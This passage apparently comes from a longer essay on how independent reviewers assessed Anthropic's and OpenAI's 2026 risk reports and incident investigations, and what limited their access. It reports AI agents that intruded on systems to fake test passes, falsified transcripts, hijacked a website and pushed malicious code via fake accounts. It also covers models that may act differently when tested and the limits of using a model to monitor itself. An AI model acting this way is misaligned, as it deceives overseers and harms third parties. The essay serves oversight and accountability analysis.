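In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because its training or safeguards were reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they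 also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason a model poses low risk matters as much as the finding that it does. If a model is safe only because it can't do much, we can infer little from that about the safety of the next model.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated how fast AI was accelerating AI research. Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because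 AI was helping with the research. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR still thought the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

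All three reviews endorsed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. How reassuring that is depends on how likely METR would have been to endorse the conclusion if it were wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is higher than Anthropic says, and that METR would endorse the conclusion 95% of the time if it were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong. METR's endorsement then lowers the reader's estimate only to about 16%. The October reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so they could easily have shared any error in it. Their criticisms are more informative than their agreement, because reviewers who just trusted Anthropic would not have made them.

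Preparing for a review can also turn up problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company found in its own records in July, and a fourth from January 2026. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed and that staff came across in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

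Britain's AI Security Institute is a different kind of outsider because its staff work for a government. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unapproved actions in nine of its 43 runs in the institute's July test, described earlier. The company and the institute published separate analyses in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were in a test. If only Anthropic had published an analysis, readers might not have known that this question was open.

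### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders study its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face intrusion: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually frank about the terms. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

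The investigation produced facts that the public could hardly have learned any other way. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fake a pass on tasks that were often impossible. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive. The reviewers also discovered that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which matters to anyone who relies on such records.

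The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. The reviewers got much less.

| What METR says a thorough investigation needs | What the reviewers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them provided for the third visit |
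| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The reviewers couldn't use the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI may have had a good reason for this restriction, but it meant the reviewers couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way again.

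They also depended on OpenAI to choose the records. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a much broader one. Greenblatt later wrote that the reviewers' understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on the last visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Until then, they had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but it was the name of an agent. Reviewers who see only the records that insiders select may end up with the insiders' understanding of events.

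The report's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. So readers can't learn from it why staff let the tests continue after the June alert or resumed them in July, which is the part of the story most like the Challenger launch decision.

OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every redaction important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and redacting the report. They stand by their conclusions, but reviewers who need to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, as Thiokol had with NASA.

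Investigators who don't need an invitation have more freedom but see less. Koch and two other campaigners write that in another incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language website, and the company kept quiet about it for weeks until outside investigators found it.

### Using the same model to review itself

The three reviewers couldn't read all of the transcripts, many of which were long enough to fill a shelf of books, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that same model. The result, which Greenblatt half-jokingly called a "slop-vestigation", was more than a thousand pages of analysis that the reviewers could only spot-check.

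Wijk and colleagues report that Sol made mistakes they didn't notice for some time. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents look better than they deserved. And because Sol had knowingly helped other agents do forbidden things, the reviewers couldn't rule out that it was lying to them, though they never caught it lying. They still think the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI, and they are probably right.

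Using another company's model might have helped, but less than one would expect. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

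In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a related bias, in which a model grading other models gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled its own. They also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies are from 2025 and mostly concern answers to test questions, so they can't show how much Sol's analysis was biased.

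Suppose two models each miss 20% of the deceptive entries in a set of records. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same 4% of entries. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, that rises to 13.6%. The second model is still worth using, but the pair misses more than three times as many deceptions as it would if the errors were independent. People would probably make different mistakes from the models, so it would help to have them read a few transcripts in full.

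Anthropic relies on its own model in similar ways. In the company's larger search for break-ins, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of the risk from Claude models. This review may catch mistakes in the argument, but few reviewers could be less independent.

### Whether these reviewers are outsiders

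METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares the Constellation workspace with company staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in a polemical newsletter, Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges counts METR's free credits and its funding from the same charitable circle as further conflicts. METR has about 35 employees to monitor companies with thousands, and Anthropic can send them away at any time.

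Despite these ties, METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. It seems independent enough to catch a miscounted survey or an overconfident argument.

The OpenAI investigation may show a blind spot that METR shares with the rest of the AI safety community. METR's own list of questions for such investigations, as The Decoder summarises it, covers the agents' reasoning, their training, the safeguards in place and the planned fixes. It doesn't include which managers decided to keep the tests running, or why, though an accident investigator would probably have asked about those decisions at the start. OpenAI's terms are therefore only part of the reason the report doesn't discuss management.

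In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake for investigators to start with the model's behaviour. Doing so could help the company defend itself, because it makes the incident look like a strange new phenomenon that nobody could have foreseen. They want investigators to start with the people who set the agents' goals, loosened the rules and resumed the tests. They see the intrusion as a series of ordinary failures by a company that the law can hold responsible.

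They are right that the managers' decisions need explaining, but the agents' behaviour does too. A company that doesn't know why its agents cheated can't be sure that a new rule will stop them, and a manager can't weigh a danger sensibly without understanding it.

The usual reply to critics who want different reviewers is that few other people are competent to do this work, and that companies would trust even fewer with their secrets. This is partly true. Nguyen and colleagues' timeline lists the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the 27 June alert, but Wijk and colleagues date that activity between 8 and 13 July. This error makes the decision to continue in June look worse than it was.

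But the reply covers only the technical part of the job. An experienced lawyer or accident investigator might be better than an AI researcher at finding out why managers resumed a test. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. Technical and non-technical outsiders can also work together. Painter (2026), METR's president, explained the incident to the subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*.

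Publishing more evidence would let other people help without being invited. Cotra points out that scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but have much less to gain from going faster. They could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones. She thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can, although she and her colleagues didn't publish the prompts they gave Sol.

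### What access costs

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what reviewers see and publish. Anthropic said it made its November redactions to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That argument suits Anthropic, but it has some merit. If AI really is accelerating research at one company, an exact account of how could help its competitors do the same.

| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers saw | What the company could do to the text |
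|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October | Its internal risk report | Veto or redact it, but it removed nothing |
| OpenAI, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board | Redact non-public information, and it removed some |
| Anthropic, November | A private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, and it removed most of the most informative evidence |

In these three cases, the reviewers who saw more secrets had to leave more out. Three cases don't establish a rule, but the trade-off makes sense, because a reviewer who sees only a finished report has little to give away. As a result, the public can't check much of the evidence for METR's most important finding, that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. METR did publish a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it was free to state its main conclusions about risk.

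Every reviewer is another person who could leak secrets or have them stolen. The risk is greater if the same reviewer works inside several competing companies, since a careless remark at one could reveal another's methods.

Reviews take time as well. METR's November review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nearly four months earlier. Companies can release new models in the meantime, so a reviewer may be describing a risk that has already changed. But hurrying can lead to mistakes. If the reviewers at OpenAI had published after their first visit, they would probably have misunderstood much of what the agents were doing.

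### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute with the three safety employees it dismissed, described earlier, was about how much staff may tell outsiders. According to Koch and co-authors, the company repeated its charge that the employees had mishandled sensitive information but gave no further evidence. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council.

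Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter argues that the investigation needed close communication with outsiders, and that he tried to follow the company's policies while it was still writing them. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked for her access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't remove it. She later opened a sensitive email by accident, and the letter says she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to a news site about AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

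Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. A company may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, and the three have an interest in defending themselves. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees. An engineer who doesn't know what he or she is allowed to share will probably say less to a reviewer, and the Hugging Face investigation depended on researchers who spoke freely. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be useful whether or not the dismissals were justified.

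The letter also asks OpenAI to keep its promise of lasting access for evaluators, but it isn't clear how firm that promise was. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to give an outside team desks, access badges and the right to publish its key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". Korbak and colleagues treat Altman's remark as a public commitment. OpenAI made a similar promise in the White House accord, but President Trump described the accord only as "morally binding".

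In October, the three were still asking OpenAI to follow through. They feared the company would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has abandoned a prominent safety initiative before. It announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.
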